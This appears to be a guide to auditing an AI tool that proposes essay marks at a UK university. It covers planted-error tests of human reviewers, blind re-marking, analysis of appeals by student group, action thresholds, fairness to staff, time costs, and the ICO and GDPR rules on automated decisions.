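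Holmes, Morin and colleagues, in *Marking consistency studies*, tried large-scale re-marking for Ofqual. Teams of up to eight examiners each marked the same 100 scripts, for 23 exam papers. The papers with the least consistent marking were largely the same ones that the exam boards' own seeding had identified, which suggests that both methods work. However, the examiners' marks varied a little more than in live marking, perhaps because less depended on the results. The researchers also left out scripts with very low marks and most of those with extra pages. A university auditing an AI tool should include such scripts, because the tool may well go wrong on unusual ones.

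#### Hiding the proposed mark from some reviewers

Another experiment measures how far reviewers follow a wrong proposal. Suppose an essay deserves 52 and the tool proposes 66. Reviewers who can't see the proposal give it 53 on average, and those who can see it give 62. Seeing the proposal has raised the average mark by nine of the 13 points between 53 and the tool's 66. The university should decide at random who sees the proposal, because otherwise the more trusting reviewers might end up in one group.

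This measures how strongly a wrong mark influences people. To find out whether the tool helps overall, the university would have to hide the proposals on a random set of ordinary scripts too, then compare the final marks given with and without proposals against blind re-marks.

#### Appeals by group

Institutions can analyse appeals at no extra cost, but the figures are hard to interpret. Suppose that 48 of 1,600 first-language writers appeal and six succeed (12.5%), while eight of 400 second-language writers appeal and four succeed (50%). The tool may be harsher on second-language writers, and the reviewers may be missing it. Or those students may appeal only when they have a very strong case, which would fit their lower appeal rate (2% against 3%). Eight appeals are too few to show which explanation is right, but the gap is a good reason to re-mark a sample from both groups. A low success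 rate for everyone proves little if the people who decide appeals can see the original mark.

### An audit for one term

A hypothetical university uses an AI tool to propose marks for 6,000 essays in one term. Twenty lecturers review about 300 each and are supposed to read them in full, at six minutes an essay. The audit below tests both the lecturers and the marks before the university releases any results.

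| Task | Who does it | Essays read | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree marks for 100 test essays | Two senior markers who aren't reviewers | 200 | 30, including discussion |
| Review test essays, 60 with wrong proposals and 40 with right ones | Each reviewer gets 15 wrong and 10 right | 500 | 50 |
| Mark test essays with the proposal hidden | Each reviewer gets nine | 180 | 18 |
| Re-mark a random sample blind | Lecturers from outside the review team | 300 | 30 |
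| Re-mark extra essays by second-language writers | The same lecturers | 40 | 4 |
| Re-mark essays with a gap of 15 marks or more | Another lecturer, also blind | About 20 | 2 |
| Set up, analyse and give feedback | Quality office, with a statistician | None | 40 |
| Total | | 1,240 | 174 |

The test essays come from the current batch, so reviewers can't recognise them from last year. Each student whose essay is used gets the mark the senior markers agreed. The software also hides its proposal on some ordinary essays, so that reviewers can't identify a test essay by its missing proposal. The supplier does not help choose the test essays.

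The log needs a separate entry each time someone marks an essay. *Quality of marking*, a guide to the data that exam boards submit, already pairs an examiner's mark with the definitive or second mark. The university should also record the AI tool's proposed mark, whether the reviewer saw it, and the final mark.

The audit supplements ordinary review. According to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*, the ICO's draft guidance says that meaningful human involvement requires someone to assess every decision about a person, and that ad hoc spot checks aren't enough.

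#### Thresholds for action

No regulator has set thresholds for this kind of audit. These seem reasonable for marks that count towards a degree:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A reviewer catches seven or fewer of her 15 planted errors | Retrain her, test her again and check some of her earlier marks |
| All reviewers together catch fewer than 60% | Make lecturers record their own mark before they see the tool's |
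| One to three serious errors in the random sample of 300 | Find the cause and re-mark similar essays |
| Four or more serious errors in that sample | Suspend the tool and mark the batch without it |
| Reviewed marks fall short of blind marks by two marks more for second-language writers than for others | Hold that group's results and re-mark their essays |
| The supplier changes the model during the term | Suspend the tool until it has passed the tests again |

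A reviewer who normally catches 70% of errors has about a 5% chance of failing by catching seven or fewer out of 15. If all 20 reviewers were that good, about one would fail through bad luck, so the first response should be retraining, never a penalty. A reviewer who normally catches only 40% would fail about 79% of the time.

The suspension rule also accounts for chance. If 3% of all marks were seriously wrong, affecting about 180 students, the sample would have only a 2% chance of containing fewer than four such marks. Before attributing the errors to the tool, the university should check which marks the tool originally proposed for those essays. If the proposed marks were right and a reviewer changed them, the university should retrain the reviewer.

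When a reviewer fails, the university also has to decide what to do with the marks she has already given. Under WJEC's *Marking quality assurance process*, the Welsh exam board can let an examiner's marks stand, adjust them, or have a senior examiner mark the scripts again. A simple adjustment is suitable only if the reviewer was consistently harsh or lenient. If she approved the tool's marks without reading the essays, her errors will go in both directions, and someone has to read them.

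#### What to publish

The university should publish the number of essays in the batch and the sample, the overall catch rate with its interval, the serious errors, any gaps between groups, and what it did about them. It should also publish the thresholds it set beforehand, so that students can see whether it kept to them. It should keep individual lecturers' results private, along with any test essays it plans to reuse. Ofqual has withheld seeding results for individual exam papers because, as Holmes and colleagues explain, publishing them could compromise the exam boards' live checks.

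### Is it fair to test staff with planted errors?

Lecturers may reasonably see planted errors as a trap set by an employer that has already cut their marking hours. A lecturer who catches seven of 15 errors because she has three minutes per essay has shown that her workload is too high. Under the EDPS checklist, organisations should look for the underlying cause of failures rather than scapegoat reviewers. They should also use planted errors only where these won't harm people or the reviewers' own performance.

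Testing reviewers this way isn't inherently unfair, since examiners work under the same kind of test every summer. The university should tell staff before the term that test essays exist, without saying which they are. It should also count the extra reading as paid work, which in the example is 34 essays, or about three and a half hours, for each reviewer. It should tell reviewers promptly what they missed, keep the results out of pay and promotion decisions, and let them challenge the agreed mark. Holmes and colleagues accept that some answers, especially in English literature, have more than one legitimate mark. If most reviewers "miss" the same error, the senior markers may be wrong.

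### When proper review costs more than the tool saves

Suppose a lecturer takes 15 minutes to mark an essay without the tool, six to read it and nine to decide the mark and write comments. With the tool, the lecturer still reads for six minutes but needs only three to decide the mark and edit the draft comments. Over 6,000 essays, this saves 600 hours, or 426 after subtracting the 174 hours for the audit, not counting the price of the software.

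If lecturers instead approved each essay in 18 seconds, they would save 1,470 hours. A university that projects a saving close to that in its business case is assuming that nobody will read the essays.

An audit is harder to justify in a small department. If the tool saves six minutes per essay, it takes 1,740 essays to recover the time spent on a 174-hour audit. A department with 600 essays would save only 60 hours, and its audit would probably take longer than that. It would need fewer test essays because it has fewer reviewers, but to show that the rate of serious errors is below 1%, it would still have to check a sample of 300 essays and find none. It could combine results from several terms, or share an audit with departments that use the same tool for similar essays, although a good overall result could then hide poor results in one department.

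If students don't get written comments, as in many final exams, the tool may save almost no time once lecturers read every script. The university should then stop using it to propose those marks, but could keep it for formative comments or test it on short answers.

UK institutions have another legal option, which is to automate marking openly. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced a general prohibition on serious automated decisions with a duty to provide safeguards, though some restrictions remain. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), published as a consultation draft in March, covers those safeguards, which include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it and get a person to intervene. A university that openly automated its marking would be more honest than one that claimed a review nobody carried out. But its students would receive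 the same wrong marks, so it would need blind re-marking even more. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR rules out this option for most marks that matter.

Whichever option the university chooses, it needs to be able to do without the tool. The ICO suggests having a manual or hybrid fallback and agreeing how long to use it while developers fix the problem. Marking all 6,000 essays by hand would take 1,500 hours. If the department has already given up those hours, it can't suspend the tool when errors reach its own threshold, and it will probably respond to four serious errors in the sample by debating whether they were serious.
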